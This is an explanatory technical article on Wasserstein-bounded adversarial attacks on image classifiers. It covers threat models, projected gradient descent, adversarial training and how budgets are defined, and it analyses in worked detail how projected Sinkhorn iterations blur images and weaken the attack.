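# Wasserstein-bounded adversarial examples: defining, finding and defending against attacks that move pixel mass

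## What it means to bound an attack by moved pixel mass

A Wasserstein-bounded adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered by moving brightness between pixels, within a limit on how much moves and how far, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to rearrange one distribution into another. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed using this distance to limit attackers. Most earlier work limited how much pixel values could change, regardless of where in the image the changes fell.

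### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. With images, the change is often so slight that a person would still give the picture its original label. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies such attacks as "evasion" and says that defending against them still needs more research. Most measurements on Wasserstein-bounded attacks, though, date from 2019 and 2020.

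Any result about these attacks holds only for a given threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients through it, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by choosing a distance D between images and a small number ε. They count an altered image z as a valid adversarial example of the clean image x if D(x, z) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels z.

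The definition makes sense only if images that are close under D share a label, and a claim of robustness under one distance doesn't cover any other. Carlini and colleagues conclude that we may learn something new about a classifier from an attack under a different distance, but the attack doesn't break a defence whose designers never claimed to withstand it. This applies, for example, to a Wasserstein attack that fools a classifier trained against per-pixel noise.

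The usual choices for D are the Lp norms of the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered and clean images. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute difference, L2 is the square root of the sum of squared differences, L1 is the sum of absolute differences, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. An L∞ budget of ε therefore means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Such budgets are precise and easy to compute with, but none of them depends on where the pixels sit, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves every Lp distance unchanged.

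### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To find an adversarial example, the attacker searches the allowed set for an image with a high loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label. The common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, is used here to increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

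Each round of PGD has two parts. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step has left the allowed set B, the attacker then replaces the result by the nearest image inside B, which is the projection:

x(t+1) = proj_B( x(t) + step ), where proj_B(w) is the z in B that minimises ‖w − z‖₂²

Projection is trivial for an L∞ ball. If a pixel has a clean value of 0.50 and a budget of 0.10, and a step raises it to 0.63, the projection sets it to 0.60, regardless of the other pixels. The step and the projection need not use the same norm. Wong and colleagues raise or lower each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient, which is the L∞ rule, and then project onto a Wasserstein ball.

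PGD finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so a classifier's accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on its true accuracy against the threat model. How tight that limit is depends on the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched over small rotations and translations instead of L∞ balls, and found that gradient steps did much worse than an exhaustive grid search.

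Adversarial training puts the same attack to work as a defence. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over z in B of L(θ, z, y)

Here θ is the classifier's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The trainer runs PGD on a training image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image rather than on the clean one. This method does not require an L∞ ball, and Wong and colleagues use it with a Wasserstein ball. In 2025, NIST listed adversarial training among the most promising defences but warned that it reduces accuracy.

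### The Wasserstein distance as a linear program

To measure an alteration by transport, treat the brightness of each pixel as a quantity of mass at that spot. Let the clean image x and the altered image z have n pixels each, and scale both so that their values sum to 1. A transport plan Π is an n × n table whose entry Π_ij is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. The cost matrix C is a table of the same size, and C_ij is the price of moving one unit of mass from i to j. Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two pixels in their main experiments, so a move to a side neighbour costs 1 per unit and a diagonal move costs √2. The Wasserstein distance is then the answer to a linear program:

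minimise ⟨Π, C⟩ = Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i

and Σ_i Π_ij = z_j for every j

and Π_ij ≥ 0 for every i and j

The first line is the total transport cost, which sums the mass moved between each pair of pixels times the cost per unit of mass. The row constraint requires all the mass at pixel i in the clean image to be assigned a destination. Mass that stays at pixel i is recorded in the entry Π_ii and adds nothing to the total. The column constraint requires the mass that ends up at pixel j to equal the new image's value there. The last line rules out moving negative mass. Together, the row and column constraints force the two images to have equal total mass, so the attacker cannot simply brighten the picture (the exact rules on brightness and pixel range need separate treatment).

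Peyré and Cuturi's monograph *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) illustrates the same program with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse i holds a stock x_i, each factory j needs a delivery z_j, and a haulier charges C_ij per unit. For images, the stocks and deliveries are the pixel masses of x and z. If the charges C_ij are distances, the lowest total charge is also a distance, since it is symmetric, is zero only for identical images, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x is the set of images z whose distance from x is at most ε.

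Comparing a four-pixel strip with three altered versions shows how the Wasserstein distance differs from the Lp norms. The clean strip is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and neighbouring pixels are one unit apart.

| Altered strip | Largest single-pixel change (L∞) | L2 change | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

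For (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0), the best plan moves 0.4 of mass one step, from the second pixel to the third, so mass times distance is 0.4. For (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), an optimal plan moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the third and 0.1 from the second to the fourth. Each portion travels two steps, so the total is again 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Optimal plans need not be unique, and sending the first pixel's share to the fourth pixel and the second's to the third gives the same total, 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1. A transport budget of 0.4 allows both strips, while an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the second, in which each pixel changes by 0.1.

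In (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4), the mass has moved one pixel further than in (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0). The two changes are the same size in every Lp norm because the same amounts have appeared and disappeared, but the longer move has twice the transport cost.

### Why anyone wanted this budget

The 2019 proposal started from image changes that people barely notice but that are very large in Lp norm. Shifting a high-contrast image one pixel to the right can change the pixels along its edges by the maximum amount, although no mass moves more than one pixel. In Wong and colleagues' six-pixel example, such a shift has a small Wasserstein distance but the maximum L∞ distance. Making every pixel somewhat greyer has a small L∞ distance but a large Wasserstein distance, because mass from the left has to travel halfway across the image. Small rotations and distortions are like the shift in that they change pixel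 values a lot but move little mass far.

Engstrom and colleagues had already shown that rotating and shifting an image can fool a classifier. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, and searched a grid of combinations for one that caused a mistake. The accuracy of standard classifiers of the time fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

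Vision models trained on larger datasets are still sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two large pretrained models, DINOv2 and open-CLIP, by finding which other image of the same class each model placed closest to a test image. A one-pixel shift chosen by an adversary changed the closest image for roughly 40% of test images. It changed the predicted label less often, for about 7% of images with DINOv2 and 15% with open-CLIP.

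A search over rotations and shifts varies only three numbers, two for the shift and one for the angle. Wong and colleagues wanted something as general as an Lp ball that still took account of where mass goes. The Wasserstein ball is that general. It is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed images stays inside it, so every point outside the ball has exactly one nearest allowed image. Because the ball is so general, it also contains rearrangements that no camera would produce.

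How far the ball covers natural shifts depends on its radius, and robustness at radius 0.1, used in the paper's headline CIFAR-10 result, does not by itself establish robustness to natural shifts and blurs. Moving a digit on a black background by one whole pixel has a transport cost of 1 per unit of mass, ten times that radius, because its centre of mass moves by one pixel and no plan can do that for less. The transport cost of shifting a photograph can be lower, because much of the mass that leaves a pixel has a near-equal replacement in a neighbouring pixel. But as Shifman and Weiss point out, a real camera movement drops a column of pixels on one side and brings in a new one on the other, so the total mass may change. In the preprint's abstract, Wong and colleagues write that transport costs "naturally cover" scaling, rotation and translation. In the conference version, the wording is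 "can naturally represent", which seems safer.

### Why the projection is hard

A PGD attack within a Wasserstein ball has to project onto that ball, which can't be done by clipping. Even checking whether an image lies inside the ball requires solving the linear program. On a one-dimensional strip, we can instead add up the mass that has to cross each border between neighbouring pixels, but on a two-dimensional grid mass can take many routes, and the distance has no closed formula.

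Projection asks for more than the check. Given a point w outside the ball, the attacker has to find the new image z and the plan Π together:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² over z and Π ≥ 0

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i, Σ_i Π_ij = z_j and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε

The strip shows why no simple rule finds the nearest allowed image. Suppose the radius is 0.2 and a gradient step from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has landed on (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 away. Halving every move gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), which is within the radius and is also what clipping would give under an L∞ radius of 0.05. But the allowed strip nearest to where the step landed is (0.46, 0.42, 0.08, 0.04), which keeps relatively more of the short movement between the middle pixels and less of the longer moves. Each pixel's value depends on all the others because every move counts toward the same radius.

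For an image with n pixels, the plan has n² entries: 16 for four pixels, 614,656 for a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, and just over a million for one colour channel of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, mention millions of variables for high-resolution images, but an unrestricted plan for one channel of a 224 × 224 photograph would need about 2.5 billion.

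An off-the-shelf quadratic program solver could compute a single projection for a small problem, but PGD needs a new projection in every round. Wong and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 attack for up to 400 rounds per image, and their adversarial training used 50 rounds of PGD inside a loop over the whole training set. They judged that exact projection would take too much computation, so they approximated it with a modified form of the Sinkhorn iterations, a fast method for estimating Wasserstein distances.

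## Defining the budget by mass, distance and pixel range

Projecting onto a set requires an exact definition of that set, and a radius alone doesn't provide one. The attacker also has to decide whether the total brightness may change, how much each move counts toward the budget, how far a single move may carry mass, and whether mass may cross from one colour to another. Researchers made some of these choices differently in 2019 and 2020, so the same ε can allow quite different images in different papers.

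### Total mass and pixel range

Wong and colleagues scaled every image so that its pixels summed to 1 before measuring distances. This scaling discards overall brightness, so a photograph and a copy at half the brightness become identical, and the distance between them is zero.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) exploited this gap in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30 and ran the dimmed images through the classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks. It classified 86% of them incorrectly, although each dimmed image was at distance zero from its original and so fell within any radius.

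We learn little from this about how well the classifier withstands moved mass. Dividing by 30 takes pure white down to about 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, where a person would also struggle to read the digit (though the paper also shows a digit that fools the classifier at a third of its brightness). Nor could the 2019 attack have found these images, because it rescales each result to the clean image's total. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule was implicit there. What they fixed was the written definition, which now reads:

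B(x, ε) = { x′ : W_p(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 }

Here W_p is the Wasserstein distance between the scaled images (p is explained below), and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values. An allowed image must be within the radius, have the same total mass as the clean one, and keep every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness).

The equal-mass rule stops dimmed copies of an image from counting as zero distance from the original. But it also puts lighting changes outside the threat model, so anyone worried about dim or overexposed pictures has to test for them separately.

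The pixel range matters most where an attack moves mass onto pixels that are already bright. In scaled units, each pixel can hold at most 1 divided by the image's total mass, so in a digit with a total mass of 100, no pixel may hold more than 1% of it. A pixel that is already white can receive mass only if it loses at least as much. Clipping the excess afterwards, as attackers do with Lp budgets, removes mass and breaks the equal-mass rule, so a valid attack needs an algorithm that enforces the range along with the other rules.

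### The price of a move

The price of a move need not be the plain distance. With d_ij as the straight-line distance between pixels i and j, the general formula for two scaled images is:

W_p(x, x′) = ( min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij d_ij^p )^(1/p)

At p = 1 the root disappears, leaving the transport cost described earlier. Wu and colleagues also used this 1-Wasserstein distance throughout. At p = 2 the transport cost uses the squared distance, so a two-pixel move adds 4 per unit of mass instead of 2, and a move of two pixels across and two down adds 8 instead of about 2.8. A higher p therefore gives the attacker more reason to keep moves short.

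One advantage of p = 1 is that the radius is easy to interpret. A radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the mass to move one pixel, or 5% to move two. The distance also grows roughly in proportion to the size of a natural change. Hu and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image's width and found average 1-Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2. The L2 distances were 5.2, 8.1 and 10.3, so they only doubled when the shift quadrupled.

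With p = 2, the budget depends on whether the radius applies before or after the root is taken. If it applies after, a radius of 0.1 limits the sum under the root to 0.01, so the attacker may move only 1% of the mass by one pixel. If the code omits the root and limits the sum itself to 0.1, the attacker may move 10% by one pixel, as at p = 1. The sum without the root also isn't a true distance, because moving a unit of mass two pixels directly gives 4, while moving it one pixel at a time through an intermediate image gives 1 + 1.

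Wong and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 5 and saw little change in the adversarial images. This is not very surprising, because a one-pixel move counts the same under every power before the root is taken. Every move between different pixels covers at least one pixel, so an image within ε at a higher power is also within ε at p = 1. A classifier that withstands every attack at p = 1 therefore also withstands every attack of the same radius at p = 2, but the reverse doesn't follow.

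The package page for the 2019 code, *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates*, lists a cost function with a default of p = 2, although the paper reports the 1-Wasserstein distance. The experiments may not have used this default, but anyone who calls the function without setting p may get a different budget from the published one. The CIFAR-10 attack script from Hu and colleagues, *attack cifar baseline*, defaults to p = 1.

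### How far mass may travel

Wu (2020), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, estimated that a full transport plan for a 224 × 224 colour image needs about 28.1 GB of memory, more than most graphics processors could hold. Wong and colleagues had already introduced local transport to keep the plan small. Mass can move only within a k × k window centred on its original pixel, so each row of the plan has at most k² entries instead of n, and one Sinkhorn iteration takes O(nk²) operations instead of O(n²).

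A 5 × 5 window cuts an MNIST plan to at most 19,600 entries, about 3% of the full plan. With the same window, the plan for the 224 × 224 colour image would take about 15 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

The drawback, as Hu and colleagues point out, is that a 5 × 5 window can't represent a shift of more than two pixels along either axis. This limit applies to the attack as a whole, because every plan starts from the clean image, so running more rounds of PGD doesn't extend it. On MNIST, where images are 28 pixels wide, it rules out a shift of 10% of the width.

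The window restricts changes to a photograph less than changes to a digit on a black background. Suppose four grey pixels in a row each hold 0.25 of the mass, and the attacker wants to move 0.1 from the first to the fourth. Moving it three pixels directly uses 0.3 units of the budget. Moving 0.1 from each of the first three pixels to the next one produces the same row, uses the same 0.3 units, and fits within even a 3 × 3 window. This works only where the pixels in between have mass to pass on. On a black background, a pixel three pixels from the edge of a white digit has no mass within the window, so the attacker cannot brighten it.

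Wong and colleagues compared window sizes on a standard classifier and one trained against L∞ noise. With a 3 × 3 window, the attack had difficulty fooling the L∞-trained classifier, while the larger windows all worked about equally well. This supports 5 × 5 as a practical choice for their attack. It is weaker evidence about attacks in general, because Hu and colleagues found that the 2019 method often used less than half of its budget, and an attack that used all of it might gain more from longer moves.

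Images found with local transport remain valid under the full threat model, as Wu and colleagues note, because every local plan is also allowed when transport is unrestricted. But a failed local attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example that requires moving pixel mass farther.

A window limits the length of each move but still lets neighbouring pixels send their mass in opposite directions, which a camera shift or a lens distortion wouldn't do. Hu and colleagues suggested limiting how much the moves vary across the image:

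Σ_ij Π_ij ‖v_ij‖² − ‖ Σ_ij Π_ij v_ij ‖²

where v_ij is the displacement from pixel i to pixel j and the plan's entries sum to 1. If all the mass moves one pixel to the right, both terms equal 1 and the variance is zero. If half moves right and half moves left, the second term is zero and the variance is 1. The difficulty is that this limit isn't convex. A plan that shifts everything right and a plan that shifts everything left both have zero variance, but their average has a variance of 1. An attacker would lose the guarantee of a unique nearest allowed image, and Hu and colleagues left the idea for later work.

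### Keeping the colour channels separate

All three groups allow mass to move between pixels within a colour channel (red, green or blue) but not between channels. Hu and colleagues say they did this to keep the problem to a two-dimensional Wasserstein distance. Moving mass between channels would require a distance between colours, which the pixel grid doesn't provide.

Treating the channels separately also saves memory. Wu's figure of 28.1 GB is consistent with three separate plans of 50,176 × 50,176 entries. By the same calculation, one plan connecting all 150,528 values would need three times as much. However, with separate channels an attacker may move red mass left and blue mass right, which leaves coloured fringes along edges.

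For colour images, the corrected definition must also require equal mass in each channel. Hu and colleagues scale each channel to sum to 1, measure the three distances and add them, but they require equal mass only for the image as a whole. Suppose the red and green channels have equal mass, and someone dims red by 20% and brightens green by 20% without pushing any pixel above 1. The total mass and the scaled channels stay the same, so the tinted image is at distance zero from the original. Their rule that mass may move only within a channel should exclude this change, but the formula doesn't include that rule. The formulation of Wu and colleagues already ensures equal mass in each channel when it moves mass only within channels, because the transport plan has to account for every unit in each one.

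### From a radius to units of brightness

Wu and colleagues leave the image unscaled and convert the radius into an absolute budget:

δ = ε × total mass

One unit of mass here is the brightness of a single colour value at its maximum, and δ measures the mass moved times the distance it moves in pixels. The examples below are illustrative calculations, not measurements from the papers, and assume an average pixel value of roughly 0.47.

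A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If they average 0.47, the total mass is about 1,444. At ε = 0.005, δ is about 7.2, so the attacker can move roughly 7 units of brightness by one pixel, or half as much by two pixels.

How visible a 7.2-unit change is depends on how the attacker distributes it. The attacker could empty two or three white pixels into black neighbours, which would show up as specks. The attacker could also take 0.1 from each of 72 values and add it to their neighbours, which would change 144 of the 3,072 values by 0.1. If the attacker could spread the changes evenly over the whole image, each value would change by about 0.005, or about one step on the 0–255 scale. All three changes have the same transport cost, but only the last would reliably escape notice.

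For a 224 × 224 colour image with the same average, the total mass is about 70,700 and δ is about 354. Spread evenly, this budget is still one step per value, but an attacker who concentrates it can empty about 118 white pixels into black neighbours, roughly the area of a square 11 pixels wide. An image with 49 times as many pixels gets 49 times the budget, so an attacker can change a small part of a large image a great deal.

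A one-pixel move also covers a smaller fraction of a higher-resolution image, 1/224 of the width of the larger image compared with 1/32 for CIFAR-10. Shifting an object by the same fraction of the width therefore takes moves seven times as long in pixels, and roughly seven times the radius. An ε of 0.005 allows the same fraction of mass to move by one pixel on both datasets, but the visual change differs.

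The budget also depends on brightness. At the same radius, a dark CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.2 gets a δ of about 3.1, a bright one with an average of 0.8 gets about 12.3, and an all-black image gets no budget. This is reasonable if we want to limit the share of the image that moves, but it means that a fixed ε allows larger absolute changes in brighter images.

Even so, 0.005 is small compared with everyday changes to an image. When Hu and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by 5° or applied their mildest blur, the average distance was 0.8. That figure adds up the three colour channels, but even a third of it is more than 50 times 0.005. Wu warns that, under any threat model, an attack with a large budget can change what an image means, in which case a new label from the classifier may not be a mistake.

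### Converting radii between papers

For a given image and p = 1, the radii of Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measure the same thing, because scaling the image to sum to 1 and allowing a transport cost of ε is equivalent to leaving it unscaled and allowing ε times the image's mass. In their results, Hu and colleagues instead report ε multiplied by the number of pixels in the image.

On MNIST, we can convert their printed values to radii by dividing by 784. Their value of 100 is a radius of about 0.13, and a radius of 0.1 is about 78 on their scale. Summing over channels makes no difference because MNIST has only one.

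The conversion on CIFAR-10 is uncertain for two reasons. The paper doesn't state whether the pixel count is 1,024 positions or 3,072 colour values. Its formula also adds three separately scaled distances, which makes the radius three times as large as on the whole-image scale if the channels have equal mass. The table gives the calculated distance on each scale when 1% of the mass in every channel moves one pixel.

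| Source | How mass enters the radius | 1% of each channel moved one pixel, on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Whole image scaled to sum to 1 | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues | Budget is ε times the total mass | 0.01 |
| Hu and colleagues, formula as written | Each channel scaled to 1, distances added, result multiplied by pixel count | 31 or 92 |
| Hu and colleagues, if the code scales the whole image | Whole image scaled to sum to 1, result multiplied by pixel count | 10 or 31 |

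Converted back to a whole-image radius, a printed CIFAR-10 value of 100 could be anything from about 0.011 to 0.098. In the appendix, Hu and colleagues say that a radius below 0.06 lets less than 6% of the total pixel mass move by one pixel. This favours whole-image scaling, since it doesn't fit the sum of three channels. The defaults in *attack cifar baseline* don't settle the pixel count, because the script sets the radius directly as ε, starting at 0.001.

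These CIFAR-10 radii can't be reliably compared with those of the other two groups until someone traces the scaling through the code. Comparisons within one table of the paper still hold, because every row uses the same scale. Even on MNIST, where the radii can be converted exactly, two attacks at the same radius may search different sets if they use different windows or if only one keeps pixels between 0 and 1.

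## Projecting onto the budget with Sinkhorn iterations

Wong and colleagues compute their projection with adapted Sinkhorn iterations, which depend on an added term that favors spread-out transport plans. This term makes each projection fast but inexact, and the error weakens the attack considerably.

### The classical Sinkhorn iteration

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, was working on the plain distance between two known histograms x and z. The cost of solving its linear program becomes prohibitive, he noted, once the histograms have more than a few hundred entries, and even an MNIST digit has 784. He added an entropy term to the transport cost:

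minimise ⟨Π, C⟩ + γ Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij

with the same row and column sums as before. The sum Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij is low when the plan spreads mass over many destinations and high when it concentrates mass on a few, so a larger entropy weight γ gives a more spread-out plan. With γ above zero the problem has exactly one solution, and *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) gives its form as a known matrix with an unknown diagonal matrix on each side. Written entry by entry:

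Π_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, where K_ij = exp(−C_ij / γ)

Instead of n² entries, we now have to find only n row factors u_i and n column factors v_j. The Sinkhorn iteration starts from any positive v and repeats two updates:

u_i = x_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j

v_j = z_j / Σ_i u_i K_ij

The first update corrects every row sum and the second corrects every column sum, but each disturbs the sums the other corrected, by less each time. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that each update amounts to multiplying every row (or column) of the current plan by its target sum divided by its current sum.

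In an example with two pixels one unit apart, let x = (0.7, 0.3) and z = (0.4, 0.6), with γ ≈ 0.43 so that K is 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Starting from v = (1, 1), the first row of the plan sums to 0.50, 0.61 and 0.67 after the first three rounds, approaching the target of 0.70. The final plan moves 0.304 to the right and 0.004 back to the left. Without the entropy term, the optimal plan would move 0.3 to the right and nothing back. The entropy term causes this small exchange in both directions, which becomes a bigger problem in the projection.

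Cuturi reported that the iteration was several orders of magnitude faster than standard transport solvers. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) later proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* that its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the input. The approximation is also good for the plain distance because, as Wu notes, the error shrinks exponentially as 1/γ grows.

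### From a distance to a projection

A projection differs from a distance in two ways. The attacker doesn't know the final image z in advance, and the transport cost is a limit to respect rather than the quantity to minimise. Wong and colleagues therefore added the entropy term to the projection problem itself:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² + γ Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij over z and Π ≥ 0

The constraints on row sums, column sums and transport cost are the same as in the exact projection, and w is again the point reached by the gradient step. The weight γ is 1/λ in the paper's notation, with λ = 1,000 on MNIST and 3,000 on CIFAR-10.

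The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to each constraint: α_i to the sum of row i, β_j to the sum of column j, and the cost multiplier ψ ≥ 0 to the transport budget. Divide the objective by γ, which doesn't change the solution, and set its derivatives with respect to Π_ij and z_j to zero. The result is:

Π_ij = exp(α_i) · exp(−ψ C_ij − 1) · exp(β_j)

z_j = w_j − γ β_j

The first line has the classical form, with u = exp(α), v = exp(β) and K_ij = exp(−ψ C_ij − 1). The cost multiplier ψ replaces the fixed 1/γ, so the algorithm must also compute how strongly to penalize long moves. The second line relates β_j to the difference between the final pixel value and the value the gradient step produced.

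Substituting both lines back into the problem leaves a function of the multipliers alone, the dual:

g(α, β, ψ) = Σ_i α_i x_i + Σ_j β_j w_j − (γ/2) Σ_j β_j² − ψ ε − Σ_ij exp(α_i) K_ij exp(β_j)

Maximising g solves the original problem. The function g has 2n + 1 unknowns, or 1,569 for an MNIST digit, compared with 615,440 in the original problem. The only remaining constraint is ψ ≥ 0.

### The three updates

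Projected Sinkhorn improves g one group of multipliers at a time. For the rows, the derivative of g is zero when

u_i = x_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j

which is exactly the classical row update. In the body of the 2019 paper, the equation for this step omits x_i and has the wrong sign, and the printed derivatives for ψ omit the −1 in the exponent. The paper's pseudo-code (its Algorithm 2) has both right, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow that. A black pixel has x_i = 0, which makes u_i = 0, and code that stores α instead of u has to handle the logarithm of zero.

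The column update is harder because the target z_j now depends on β_j. Write s_j = Σ_i u_i K_ij. The mass arriving at pixel j has to equal the pixel's final value:

s_j exp(β_j) = w_j − γ β_j

Since β_j appears both inside and outside an exponential, ordinary algebra can't isolate it. The Lambert W function exists for equations of this kind. W(a) is the number t for which t·exp(t) = a, so W(0) = 0 and W(e) = 1. With it, the solution is:

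β_j = w_j/γ − W( (s_j/γ) · exp(w_j/γ) )

Putting this into z_j = w_j − γ β_j shows that z_j is γ times the Lambert term. The final pixel value therefore can't be negative, even if the gradient step pushed w_j below zero.

For the cost multiplier, the slope of g is ⟨Π, C⟩ − ε, the amount by which the current plan exceeds the budget. There is no formula for the best ψ, so the algorithm takes one Newton step, which divides the slope by the curvature:

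ψ ← ψ + (⟨Π, C⟩ − ε) / Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij²

A plan that costs too much raises ψ, which makes long moves rarer in the next iteration. If the step would make ψ negative, the algorithm halves it until ψ stays at or above zero. The whole procedure is:

```
input: clean image x (summing to 1), stepped image w,
       cost matrix C, radius ε, entropy weight γ

v_j = 1/n for every j;  ψ = 1

repeat until the dual g stops changing:
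    K_ij = exp(−ψ C_ij − 1)
    u_i  = x_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j                    (rows)
    s_j  = Σ_i u_i K_ij
    β_j  = w_j/γ − W((s_j/γ) exp(w_j/γ))         (columns)
    v_j  = exp(β_j)
    slope     = Σ_ij u_i K_ij v_j C_ij − ε
    curvature = Σ_ij u_i K_ij v_j C_ij²
    step      = slope / curvature                (budget)
    while ψ + step < 0:  step = step / 2
    ψ = ψ + step

return z_j = w_j − γ β_j for every j
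```

Each iteration needs eight operations on n × n tables, against two for the classical version.

### Two pixels by hand

Suppose the clean image x is (1, 0), the pixels are one unit apart, the radius is 0.2, and the gradient step has changed nothing, so w = x. Then w is at the centre of the ball, and an exact projection returns it unchanged.

With γ = 0.1, the first iteration of projected Sinkhorn gives (1.035, 0.137) and lowers ψ from 1 to 0.54, because the plan uses less than the full budget. These values sum to 1.17, so stopping early can return an image with too much mass. By the third iteration, a full Newton step would make ψ negative, so the halving rule shortens the step. The iterations converge to (0.894, 0.106).

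We can check this limit directly. If a share m of the mass moves to the second pixel, the objective is m² + γ( m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m) ), and its derivative is zero when

2m = γ log( (1 − m) / m )

For γ = 0.1 the solution is m ≈ 0.106, so the projection moves 10.6% of the mass of an image that it should have left unchanged. For γ = 0.001 the share falls to about 0.3%. The share never reaches zero, because the right-hand side grows without limit as m approaches zero.

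Even an error of 0.3% accumulates, because PGD projects again in every round. With γ = 0.1 and no gradient steps, the share moved is 0.106 after one projection, 0.182 after two and 0.200 after three, so blur alone uses the whole budget in three rounds. With γ = 0.001, this takes about 180 rounds. Wong and colleagues saw severe blurring on real images when they tried larger entropy weights. The attack found no adversarial examples at γ = 1 or γ = 0.1, and almost none at γ = 0.01.

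In a uniformly grey image, the entropy term causes no visible blur but can still use up the budget. Let the clean image be (0.5, 0.5), again with radius 0.2 and w = x. The entropy-weighted plan sends 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and 0.1 back. The image is unchanged, so its Wasserstein distance from the original is zero, but the plan's transport cost is 0.2, the entire budget. Now suppose a gradient step produces (0.4, 0.6), which is at distance 0.1, well within the radius. At γ = 0.1, the projection returns roughly (0.425, 0.575), which undoes a quarter of the step.

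### How the error weakens the attack

In real images, neighbouring pixels of similar brightness exchange mass that cancels out, while at an edge more mass moves from the bright side to the dark side than back. All this movement counts toward the constraint ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε, although the Wasserstein distance between the two images may be much smaller than the plan's cost.

This also explains a pattern that Wong and colleagues had presented as a strength. Their perturbations followed the outlines of the objects in the image, whereas L∞ perturbations also changed the background. Wu and colleagues argued that the outlines came from the entropy term. When they ran a different attack with a small entropy weight, it changed only a few pixels, and the outlines appeared when they raised the weight. Their explanation seems convincing to me, since we would expect any blur to leak at edges.

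To measure the error without a classifier, Wu and colleagues drew two random vectors of 400 values, treated them as 20 × 20 images of equal mass, and projected one onto balls around the other. The distance between them was 0.797. For a radius of 0.5, the exact projection lies on the boundary, at 0.500. For a radius of 1.0, the starting point is already inside the ball, so projection should leave it at 0.797. They used a 5 × 5 window and computed the resulting distances with an exact linear-program solver.

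| Entropy weight γ | Distance at radius 0.5 (iterations) | Distance at radius 1.0 (iterations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.267 (28) | 0.356 (21) |
| 0.0002 | 0.402 (44) | 0.498 (111) |
| 0.0001 | 0.437 (205) | 0.555 (197) |
| 0.00005 | numerical failure | numerical failure |
| Exact projection | 0.500 | 0.797 |

Even at the smallest weight that worked, the point inside the ball lost 30% of its distance from the centre, because the entropy term can outweigh the squared-distance term that is supposed to define the projection. By a rough calculation for random vectors like these, returning the clean image would make the squared-distance term only about 0.0008. Spreading each pixel's mass evenly over its 25 possible destinations lowers the entropy term by up to γ log 25, which is about 0.0032 at γ = 0.001. Wu and colleagues make the same argument more generally and add that the imbalance gets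 worse as the number of pixels grows, so larger images need smaller weights.

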